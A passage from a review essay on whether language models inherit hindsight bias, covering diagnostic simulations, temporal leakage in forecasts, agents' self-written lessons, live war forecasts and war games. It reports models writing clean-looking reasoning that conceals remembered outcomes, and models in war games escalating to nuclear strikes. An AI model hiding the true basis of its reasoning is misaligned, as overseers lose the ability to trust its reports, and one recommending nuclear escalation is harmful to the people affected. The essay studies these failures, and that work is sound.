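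In one of its examples, a patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, so it ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

The difference from Ling's result may come from how the models could gather evidence. In Ling's experiment, each request could release only one fact, and a program matched requests to facts largely by the words they shared. Nori and colleagues let models ask several questions at once, order many tests and get answers from a gatekeeper that could understand them. In their 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model without the five roles was right 78.6 per cent of the time, but it spent an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for doctors. It seems to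 have made up for poor choices by ordering many tests. With the five roles, the same model was right 79.9 per cent of the time and spent $2,397 per case. So models may really be weak at choosing evidence, but better instructions may reduce that weakness without new training data.

Much of the later improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), which is a reason to be cautious about the results from small models in the studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Zeng and Zhang. The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists would handle the hardest cases. This limitation affects the claim that AI beats doctors more than the question here. The AI system gathered evidence in stages and usually reached the right answer, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument's fifth premise.

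### What a finished case can test

The Microsoft cases come from retrospective accounts, which a journal publishes after someone has solved the case. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV's emergency records. To keep the gatekeeper from giving away the diagnosis, Nori and colleagues designed it to withhold interpretations and hints, and asked doctors to check 508 of its answers. The doctors flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. The researchers also set aside the 56 most recent journal cases for a final test, partly because many had appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

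The gatekeeper also has to answer when someone orders a test that the real patient never had. At first it replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the questioner was on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result instead, which it does with access to the final diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether giving a simulator the diagnosis makes its blood and urine results reveal the disease. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's other information had almost no effect, changing how well a separate program could identify the disease by at most 1.4 percentage points. Simulated results were less informative than real ones. But when one simulator was given both the diagnosis and the discharge history, it changed 61 per cent of the unexpectedly normal results to the abnormal values typical of the disease, compared with 39 per cent when it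 was given only the patient's sex and complaint.

This may have helped models that relied on the results. In 175 cases of diseases that such tests usually reveal, the stronger of two models was right 4 percentage points more often with the better-informed simulator. This finding is exploratory, and the simulators were open models weaker than the best commercial ones. Still, it resembles what happened to the misleading readings in NASA's summary of Apollo 13, because the simulator had been given the diagnosis and made the evidence fit it.

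Any hindsight in the cases would help the doctors too, so the comparison between doctors and AI is probably more trustworthy than the 83 per cent score. Hindsight could still help the AI more if models are better at matching a well-chosen detail to the many published cases they have read.

Simulated cases can show whether a system asks sensible questions, controls its spending and revises its diagnosis when a result contradicts it. They are less suited to testing for the other predicted weaknesses. Every journal case has a diagnosis that somebody eventually found, so a system is not penalized for assuming that every patient is ill. Nor is it penalized for accepting every report, because the gatekeeper's answers all fit the case. Liebergot, by contrast, had to decide whether to believe the gauges. The simulated patient also does not get worse while the system works. The price of tests partly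 stands in for delay, but an expensive test and a late one cause different problems in an emergency.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Nobody will know those patients' diagnoses when the system starts asking questions, so the cases cannot contain hindsight.

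### Is the training text to blame?

These studies all measure what models do, but none varies the text a language model learned from. They therefore provide little evidence on the argument's fourth premise, that models inherit the distortions of retrospective accounts. The doctors' scores are also a reason not to read too much into a model's low score. Doctors spend years making decisions about patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet, and they still did badly on the hardest cases. A case can be difficult at the start simply because the decisive fact has not appeared.

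Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate word-counting program on each kind of text, and the results support the same conclusion. The program trained on arrival-time records was right for 33.1 per cent of new patients, and the one trained on benchmark-style summaries was right for 48.1 per cent. This gap was about as large as the language models' gap, even though the first program was tested on the same kind of record it had trained on. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how much information the records contain, which changing the training text could not alter.

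For a more direct test, researchers could use the same database to train one copy of a language model on discharge histories and another on arrival-time records of the same patients, then give both copies the arrival-time records of new patients. If the first copy did worse, the training text would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to rewrite both sets of records in the same style. Otherwise, the first copy might do worse only because it had not been trained on triage nurses' abbreviations.

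## Tests of whether models can set a known outcome aside

A developer could test an emergency agent on past emergencies, but the training data for the agent's model usually includes accounts of how they ended. Suppose the model received the American cables from Iran up to October 1978 and predicted that the Shah would fall. The prediction might be based on the cables or on history books in the training data.

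A simple remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. If it cannot do so, old emergencies make poor tests. But the model may still reason well in a new emergency, when nobody knows the outcome. Researchers have much better evidence that models fail to suppress remembered outcomes than that they reason badly when they do not know the outcome.

### Forecasting questions with old answers

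In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers to 201 questions were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends. The other 276 answers came out after the latest cutoff, so no model could have read them. The researchers told the models to use only what they could have known before 1 January 2023, when none of the answers had come out. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

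The researchers used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability a model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a model that answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48 per cent of this advantage overall, with 91 per cent removed on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress, which would make a famous disaster a worse test than an obscure one.

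The newer questions might have been harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus, judged on the first two weeks of predictions for each question, scored about the same on both sets: 0.243 on the newer questions and 0.232 on the older ones. But they could read the latest news, while the models had to answer as if it were January 2023, two years or more before the newer answers came out, and predicting that far ahead is harder for anyone.

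A comparison between two models addresses this objection better. GPT-5.1's training text ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's a few months later. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek was slightly weaker on questions neither could have read about.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not remove their advantage on older questions, even though the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned anything after January 2023. The advantage was larger in the three models trained to reason before answering.

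| | Three reasoning-optimised models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning free of later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Remaining advantage in Brier score, answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining advantage, with written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues think this training rewards both correct answers and presentable reasoning, so a model that has memorized an outcome learns to produce a presentable argument for it. The comparison cannot establish that, because the three models are also among the strongest in the group and may have memorized more outcomes. Whatever the cause, someone who checked an agent's reasoning for signs of hindsight would usually find none.

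Occasionally a forecast did draw on the model's memory of later events. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 per cent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, but they ratified months after the date at which the model's knowledge was supposed to stop. On a similar question about June 2025, whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration, the model had no remembered answer to use. It worked from a rate of about one new signatory a month, which makes the chance of at least one signature 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent, and it answered 67 per cent. This method was sensible, although no country signed.

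The study gives little reason to think that models reason worse than people when the outcome is unknown. On the newer questions the models averaged 0.24, about the same as the human forecasters, who had access to current news. Neither group did much better than it would have by answering 50 per cent every time. The researchers tested only instructions, not training that teaches a model to disregard information from after a given date.

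### How much later knowledge gets through

Temporal leakage is the use of later knowledge in a judgment meant to rest only on earlier information. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured it on four kinds of task. For share prices and the dates of events, they first checked that a model knew the answer, since it could not leak something it had never learned. They then asked the question as though the date were earlier, with or without an explicit instruction not to use later information. The models date from 2024, so the figures describe older systems.

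| Leakage rate, without / with the instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price one year ahead | 86.6% / 7.2% | 86.6% / 43.9% | 36.2% / 5.9% |
| Exact date of an event one week ahead | 67.3% / 38.0% | 60.3% / 26.7% | 97.4% / 97.7% |
| Exact date of an event one year ahead | 12.1% / 3.5% | 27.9% / 1.9% | 86.1% / 71.7% |
| Facts about a Wikipedia topic | 12.5% / 10.2% | 19.8% / 20.8% | 13.8% / 14.0% |
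| Notable research papers so far | 82.0% / 86.1% | 66.2% / 80.5% | 78.4% / 77.3% |

A forecast share price counted as leaked if it came within 3 per cent of the real one. With the instruction, GPT-4o's leakage rate fell from 86.6 to 7.2 per cent, but its average distance from human analysts' published forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. It seems to have avoided the price it remembered by giving a bad forecast rather than by working out what a sensible person would have expected. Gemini's leakage also fell sharply, but its forecasts stayed about as close to the analysts' as before.

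Leakage was highest for events only a week from the cutoff. Liu and colleagues suggest that models judge dates by which things tend to appear together in text, and so confuse events just before a cutoff with events just after it. This would be a serious weakness in a replay of a past emergency, because developers often most want to test the last days before the disaster.

The event questions, however, ask for the exact date of a disaster or upset that nobody could have predicted, so the only correct response is to decline. A model that supplies the date may have treated the question as a test of historical recall. Gemini's results support this reading. When the researchers asked it to check its answer for later information and try again, its leakage on events a week away fell from 97.4 to 20.0 per cent. Wording also made a large difference in one of the hindsight experiments on people.

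### Memory and judgment in the same forecast

On 28 July 2020, a headline reported that shares in Kodak had tripled on news of a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The language model Llama-3.3-70B rated the news, with complete confidence, as good for the share price, which rose another 318 per cent the next day. The model may have based its answer on the general idea that a large loan helps a company, or on a record of the rise in its training data.

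To tell the two apart, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day or whether it did not know. They measured its memory, L, as the probability it gave to "up" plus the probability it gave to "down". For Kodak, L was almost 1. They then fitted this equation to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, with adjustments for differences between companies and periods:

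next day's return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (forecast × L) + error

If β₃ is above zero, the model's forecasts are more informative about outcomes it remembers. The estimates were 0.141 for β₁ and 0.162 for β₃, so a forecast's weight rose from 0.141 when the model showed no memory of the outcome to 0.303 when it recalled the outcome with full confidence. A test on companies' investment plans, using transcripts of their earnings calls, gave a similar but weaker result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which sets out the same test, reports that the effect of memory disappeared for events after the model's training cutoff in December 2023.

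The 0.141 matters as much as the 0.162. Some of the model's skill came from memory, but its forecasts still carried information about returns it did not remember. A developer would overestimate the model's forecasting ability by looking only at its overall record, and underestimate it by dismissing the whole record as memory.

The average memory score, L, peaked at 0.88 for 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It was 0.016 for 2023 and zero for 2024. L measures how readily the model claimed to know an answer, so the peak does not prove that its recall of 2020 was accurate. But if models claim to know most about the periods that people wrote about most, they will be hardest to test on major crises. The low figure for 2023 also suggests that a model may have little knowledge of the last year before its official cutoff.

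### Reading the outcome and then ignoring it

In the forecasting tests, the outcome was in the model's memory. Other researchers have instead put the outcome in the text given to the model, as in the experiments on people.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4. One experiment tested how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the effect was much larger in the models than in people. This fits what Almeida and colleagues found across their experiments, where models often exaggerated human effects, partly because a model's repeated answers varied less than the answers of different people.

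Medical researchers have looked for the same bias in newer models. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how models' judgments change when they see a patient's complete timeline, including later events. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes the shifts that Matsuura and colleagues found as consistent with hindsight. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses a similar design. A model sees all the objective evidence in a case but has to decide as of an earlier point, and reviewers mark any decision that explicitly relies on later evidence. Counting only explicit cases could miss a good deal of hindsight, because the reasoning in the forecasting study looked clean.

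Jhang ran a more direct experiment, with 90 short everyday situations that each had two possible results. The models estimated the probability of each result in one of four conditions:

- they did not know what had happened
- they read that a result had happened, and had to set it aside and predict from the situation alone
- they read the result and got the same question, but no instruction to set it aside
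- they read the result and then simply had to say how likely it was

The four model set-ups that reached this test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash) gave slightly lower estimates in the second condition than in the first, whereas hindsight bias would have made them higher. The models seem to have overcorrected, though probably by only a few percentage points. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and those of one Gemini setting by 0.9. Both increases are far smaller than the shift in Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment.

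Jhang planned to test only for a shift towards the known outcome, so the shift away from it is a descriptive result, not a confirmed finding. The situations are also much simpler than an emergency, and they come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training.

Jhang mainly wanted to know whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce such biases, and it did not do so reliably. In the fourth condition, the model has just read that the result happened, so its answer should be close to 100 per cent. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 10 points further from 100 per cent, but moved Sonnet's about 4 points closer.

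These small shifts seem hard to reconcile with the forecasting results, where half the advantage remained despite instructions. One plausible explanation is that it matters where the model got the outcome. If the outcome is in the prompt, the model can identify the sentence it has to discount, but an outcome learned in training has no such location and can affect an estimate without appearing in the reasoning. No experiment has yet compared the two cases using the same events. If this explanation is right, a model should be better at discounting hindsight in an after-action report it is reading than in reports it was trained on.

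### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Many AI agents now keep notes on their work. After a task, a program prompts the model to write down lessons, then supplies the note before the next similar task. Like short after-action reports, these notes are written after the outcome is known. Nakayashiki tested whether the notes give bad advice when a task went badly because of bad luck.

The experiment used 256 invented settings, or "worlds". Each had a routine task, such as sending invoices or exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it at the same cost. A log recorded how often each tool had worked. In one sample world, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84 per cent) and the other in 145 of 240 (60 per cent). One more failure would make the better tool's record 202 of 241, still 84 per cent. Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that no single result could make the worse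 tool the better choice.

The model then read a scripted account of the previous run, in which an agent had picked either the better or the worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, so either choice could end in success or temporary failure. Baron and Hershey separated decision from result in the same way in their surgeon case.

The model wrote a lesson from that account using the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. In a new session, the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one note, then chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson, a lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the plan and analysis code before collecting any of them.

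Models chose the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of next runs after reading a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool. When they read an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success, the rate was 0.4 per cent in each case. They could see the same log each time. Without a misleading lesson, they nearly always treated one failure as unimportant, so the experiment is not evidence that they reason badly about chance in general.

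Results varied widely around the average. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns show the results after Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons.

| | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with advice to judge the decision | Lesson, one instruction for both outcomes |
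|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
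| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so a low score could come from writing better lessons or from reading them more sceptically. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Grok 4.7 drew a much broader conclusion from one bad run, in a lesson titled "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone".

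Other lessons were reasonable, but the reader misapplied them. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other within the same run. In the next session, it cited that advice to start with the worse tool, even though the failed run was over. People can make the same mistake when a written procedure is unclear about when it applies.

Some of the switches may have been reasonable. The lessons raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points in the half of the worlds where, according to the log, failures were independent of one another. They raised it by about 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure might have meant that the tool had developed a fault. But the lesson contained no information about the tools that wasn't already in the log and the report of the last run. If the failure was a good reason to switch, it should have been an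 equally good reason when the model was given an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

The lesson also had an effect only when it appeared with the reported failure. Models that read the same lesson after a successful run chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only restated the failure, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the advice and how much from a second mention of the failure.

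#### Why good luck did no harm

A lucky success with the worse tool produced hardly any lessons in its favour, although outcome bias should work in both directions. Models chose the worse tool 0.4 per cent of the time after reading a lesson from such a success and 0.3 per cent after an irrelevant note. This rules out a large average effect but not a small one. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it.

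Nakayashiki offers an explanation that the experiment did not test. When an attempt fails, the model is told to think about why it failed and how to prevent the failure, which assumes that something was wrong with the attempt. After a lucky success, the log contains evidence against the worse tool. Similarly, an accident investigator who concluded that everyone had acted sensibly and been unlucky might be right, but the report would seem incomplete.

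#### Changing the instructions

The first of the two changes added three sentences. They told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, that one outcome proves little, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This lowered the average rate of worse choices from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. The second change lowered it to 3.1 per cent by using a single set of instructions for successes and failures and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change.

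Neither change helped every model. Mistral Large 4 barely responded to either, Grok 4.7 did better with the advice to judge the decision, and Qwen 3.8 Max did much better with the single instruction. Unlike the original, the single instruction used neutral wording and gave the option to change nothing, so it is not clear which difference caused most of the improvement. Testing whether an agent resists bad orders would not have revealed the problem. Kimi K3 never followed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 almost never did, but both followed their own misleading lessons about one time in ten.

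All the failures in the experiment were temporary. An agent that ignored the latest result and always chose by the log would have made no mistakes, so the test could not penalise a model for learning too little. On Apollo 13, several instruments had already failed harmlessly, and the controllers were slow to accept that the next strange readings were real. An instruction that makes an agent less likely to overreact to one failure might also make it slower to notice that something has broken. A test for emergency agents would need to mix chance failures with real faults, and count both the unnecessary switches and the necessary ones that the agent missed.

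## Models observed in crises that were still unfolding

While a crisis is still unfolding, its outcome cannot be in a model's training data. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back the same day. The war began after the training cutoffs of the models then in use, so researchers could question the models about it with much less concern that the answers were already in the training data.

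Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the attack, and 6 March. For each moment, they collected news articles published before it by outlets such as Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News, leaving in repetition and conflicting reports. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and when it became too long for the prompt, they dropped the oldest articles. Five models read the articles and gave probabilities for 42 checkable questions, three to five at each moment. They also answered five broader questions at every moment, such as how the war might end.

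The researchers then checked what had happened by mid-March, allowing at least a week for each question, and scored every answer:

score = 1 − |p − y|

Here p is the forecast and y is the outcome, as in the Brier score, but a higher score is better. The models averaged 0.72, compared with the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

| Theme | Average score | Best-answered question | Worst-answered question |
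|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 | Will energy importers look for other suppliers? (0.91) | Will international navies escort merchant ships? (0.34) |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 | Will Iran retaliate? (0.88) | Will the US put sanctions or diplomacy before force? (0.48) |
| Spread and escalation | 0.67 | Will governments close or cut back embassies? (0.91) | Will Iran leave its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? (0.18) |
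| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 | Will the US and Israel target Iran's new leaders? (0.86) | Will bodies such as the EU or UN push for talks? (0.33) |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models follow chains of economic cause and effect better than they read ambiguous political intentions. This may be right, but many of the economic questions were also easier. Once Qatar had stopped producing natural gas, few people would have doubted that its customers would look for other suppliers. In every theme, including economics, the models did worst on a question that depended on what governments would decide.

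Some of the models' reasoning was good. The day before the United States attacked Iran, they put the chance of a strike at 81 per cent on average. Several argued that the United States had sent too large a force to withdraw without losing credibility. They had some help from a news report of 18 February, which had already quoted a 90 per cent chance of military action. Once the war began, they mostly predicted that Iran would aim at military bases, even though its officials had threatened unlimited retaliation. They also noted that Iran's restrained response to an attack in June 2025 might be a poor guide to what it would do this time.

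Some of GPT-5.4's answers were hard to reconcile. It gave a 75 per cent chance of American strikes but, on a separate question, about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy first. It gave a lot of weight to reports of "progress" in talks in Geneva. Gemini put the chance of Britain joining the war at about 65 per cent, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, although the British government had stayed out of the first strikes. Both errors fit the prediction that models would trust reports too much, but the models' scepticism about Iran's threats does not.

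The evidence on false alarms is also mixed. No model predicted a world war, but the models' average probability that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments was 82 per cent, and Iran had not done so by mid-March. But the question had no deadline, so their estimates may have covered a longer period than the one the researchers scored.

### From a quick end to a long war

In the first two days, the models predicted that the fighting would be short. Claude forecast a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks, and Gemini predicted that the next two to four weeks would be decisive. By 6 March, Claude forecast that a formal framework would take six to twelve weeks, and Gemini predicted that hostilities would last three to six months. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi predicted that major fighting would ease within weeks but leave a frozen conflict. The models' explanations now emphasized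 ammunition shortages and the economic damage from disrupted oil shipments more than diplomacy.

Each time they asked a question, the researchers used a fresh prompt with a different set of articles and none of the model's earlier answers, so the model had no previous opinion to change. The study shows that forecasts follow the news, but it did not test whether an agent can give up a diagnosis it has committed itself to. Models had difficulty with this in the intensive-care experiment, where they did worse after seeing their own previous estimate.

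### How live was the live test?

Some later information also seems to have leaked into the study. One question, set on 28 February, asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, a development the study's timeline dates to 3 March, and listed Iranian strikes on bases in five countries. It then put the chance of retaliation at 95 per cent. The other four models treated retaliation as a possibility and gave estimates of 80 to 90 per cent.

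The most likely source of temporal leakage is an article that its publisher updated without changing the original date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a similar problem with articles that are misdated in Google's index. A training cutoff does not rule out this leakage if researchers collect the news afterwards. They would need to save each page at the time.

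Hindsight also influenced the choice of moments. The researchers asked five people in the Middle East which events since the war began they remembered most vividly, then combined their answers with a review of the news. This made the questions more relevant to people living through the war, but it probably left out alarms that came to nothing and that people soon forgot.

Another problem is that the scoring rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Saying 100 per cent raises the expected score to 0.70. The Brier score does not have this flaw. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results and warn against using the scores to rank models. Two small models, from Google and Alibaba, tied for the highest score of 0.75, while the more cautious GPT-5.4 came last with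 0.63. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the models' probabilities were well calibrated.

The study's main limitations are that it covered only one war, through news reports, and that the models only commented on it. They could not request another report, or give an order and learn that it had failed. They also answered each question only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. The study is therefore weak evidence about how models would manage a crisis, though it is good evidence that they can discuss an unfinished one sensibly.

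### Forecasts of events nobody has seen

Larger forecasting tests give a better idea of the models' calibration. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models.

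The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses statistics to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems have kept improving while the human side of the comparison has not been updated. The institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

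Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows entrants this price. By 11 August, 442 of the entrants with enough results to judge had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it shows little about independent judgment and would not help in an emergency without a betting market.

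Results from Metaculus are less favorable to the models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, ordinary commercial models were approaching the site's crowd forecast in May 2026 but were still far behind its professional forecasters. The comparison excluded systems built specifically for forecasting.

Even on the more cautious reading, the best AI systems are good forecasters. They learned largely from the same public text as other models, so a system trained on that text can still make sensible estimates about events nobody has seen. There is therefore little reason to expect the second predicted deficit, poorly calibrated doubt, in systems built to forecast. But an emergency agent would have minutes instead of days, and often could not look up how frequently similar events happen.

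Models seem worse at revising a forecast than at making one. In EvolveCast, a 2025 test that Li, Li and Zhou summarise, models received new evidence after making a prediction. Their revisions were usually too small and inconsistent. This agrees with the intensive-care results and with the prediction that an agent would be slow to revise a view.

### War games

War games let researchers study how models act in a crisis, because the models' choices affect what happens next. The ending of a game is not known in advance, though the game may resemble past crises with known outcomes.

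Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, gave five models the role of decision makers in invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, one of the researchers, told Politico that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". According to The Decoder, she and her team suspect the training data is the cause, because the literature covers conflicts much more than crises that people defused. The models they tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*), are now very old.

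Newer models have behaved similarly in some games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

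In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions among its options, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, at 6.9 per cent of choices. This resembles the predicted tendency to overlook options that nobody tried, but here the options were listed.

The models were sometimes too slow to expect an attack. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Before the final turn, Gemini noted that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real nuclear strike, but it still predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. An agent that had learned mainly from accounts of disasters should instead have been too quick to expect an attack. Gemini did, however, stick to a view of its opponent that had worked earlier.

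GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne placed the available actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested a known end point more directly, in 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games, 42.5 per cent of the games where players could communicate, and all the games where players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. In game theory, a fixed end gives players less reason to cooperate because there will be no later rounds in which to benefit. The models could have been responding to this incentive rather than reflecting an excess of war histories in their training data.

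Escalation is also less common in some other tests. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a country should do in a crisis, with 76 scenarios about escalation. Each model chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of its answers, and most of these were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. This inconsistency would be a serious fault in an emergency adviser, and none of the seven predictions covers it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

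### Did the books teach models to escalate?

Schneider's hypothesis is a version of the selection argument, which Panda and Reddie (2026) develop further in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while few authors have written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. The private discussions in which officials question those threats probably never reach a training corpus.

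The last point closely matches the argument's second premise, but the point about public threats complicates the usual remedy. Threats made during a crisis are live records, and a model trained on more of them might become more aggressive. Training on private records would not necessarily make it more restrained either. On the Kennedy tapes, nearly all the advisers oppose the trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

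That crisis is also a poor example of the gap in the literature. Historians have studied it in more detail than almost any other, though The Decoder mentions it as a peaceful resolution that writers rarely cover in detail. Schneider's hypothesis would be more convincing for confrontations that ended so quietly that hardly anyone wrote about them.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the rules of the games may cause the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's players chose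 from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say which difference mattered, and they do not claim to have refuted the training-data explanation.

They also describe some Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have been repeating history instead of responding to their situation. This is clearer evidence of the influence of retrospective text than escalation is, because nothing in the game required an invasion that year. It also suggests that hindsight may affect how models act in a fictional crisis if it closely resembles a famous one.

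*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of the training text. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a nuclear-armed country that was winning easily against an opponent unable to retaliate. An instruction in English told the model which language to reason in. The model launched a nuclear attack in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

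Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. Japanese has everyday words for people and things that survived the atomic bombs, including pianos and streetcars. If this explanation is right, some of the restraint comes from retrospective accounts, written by people who knew what the weapons had done. Training a model on fewer such accounts could then make it more dangerous.

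But Touchent could not inspect the models' training data, and developers' safety training might also work differently in each language. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The experiment shows that changing the language can change a decision, but it does not show that a shortage of writing about defused crises causes escalation.

None of these experiments varied the training text or counted how many defused crises it contained. A direct test would train copies of one model on different mixtures of crisis histories, then have them play the same game with the same goals. Until someone does this, Schneider's hypothesis remains plausible, but the effects of goals and deadlines have better experimental support.

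### Software outages

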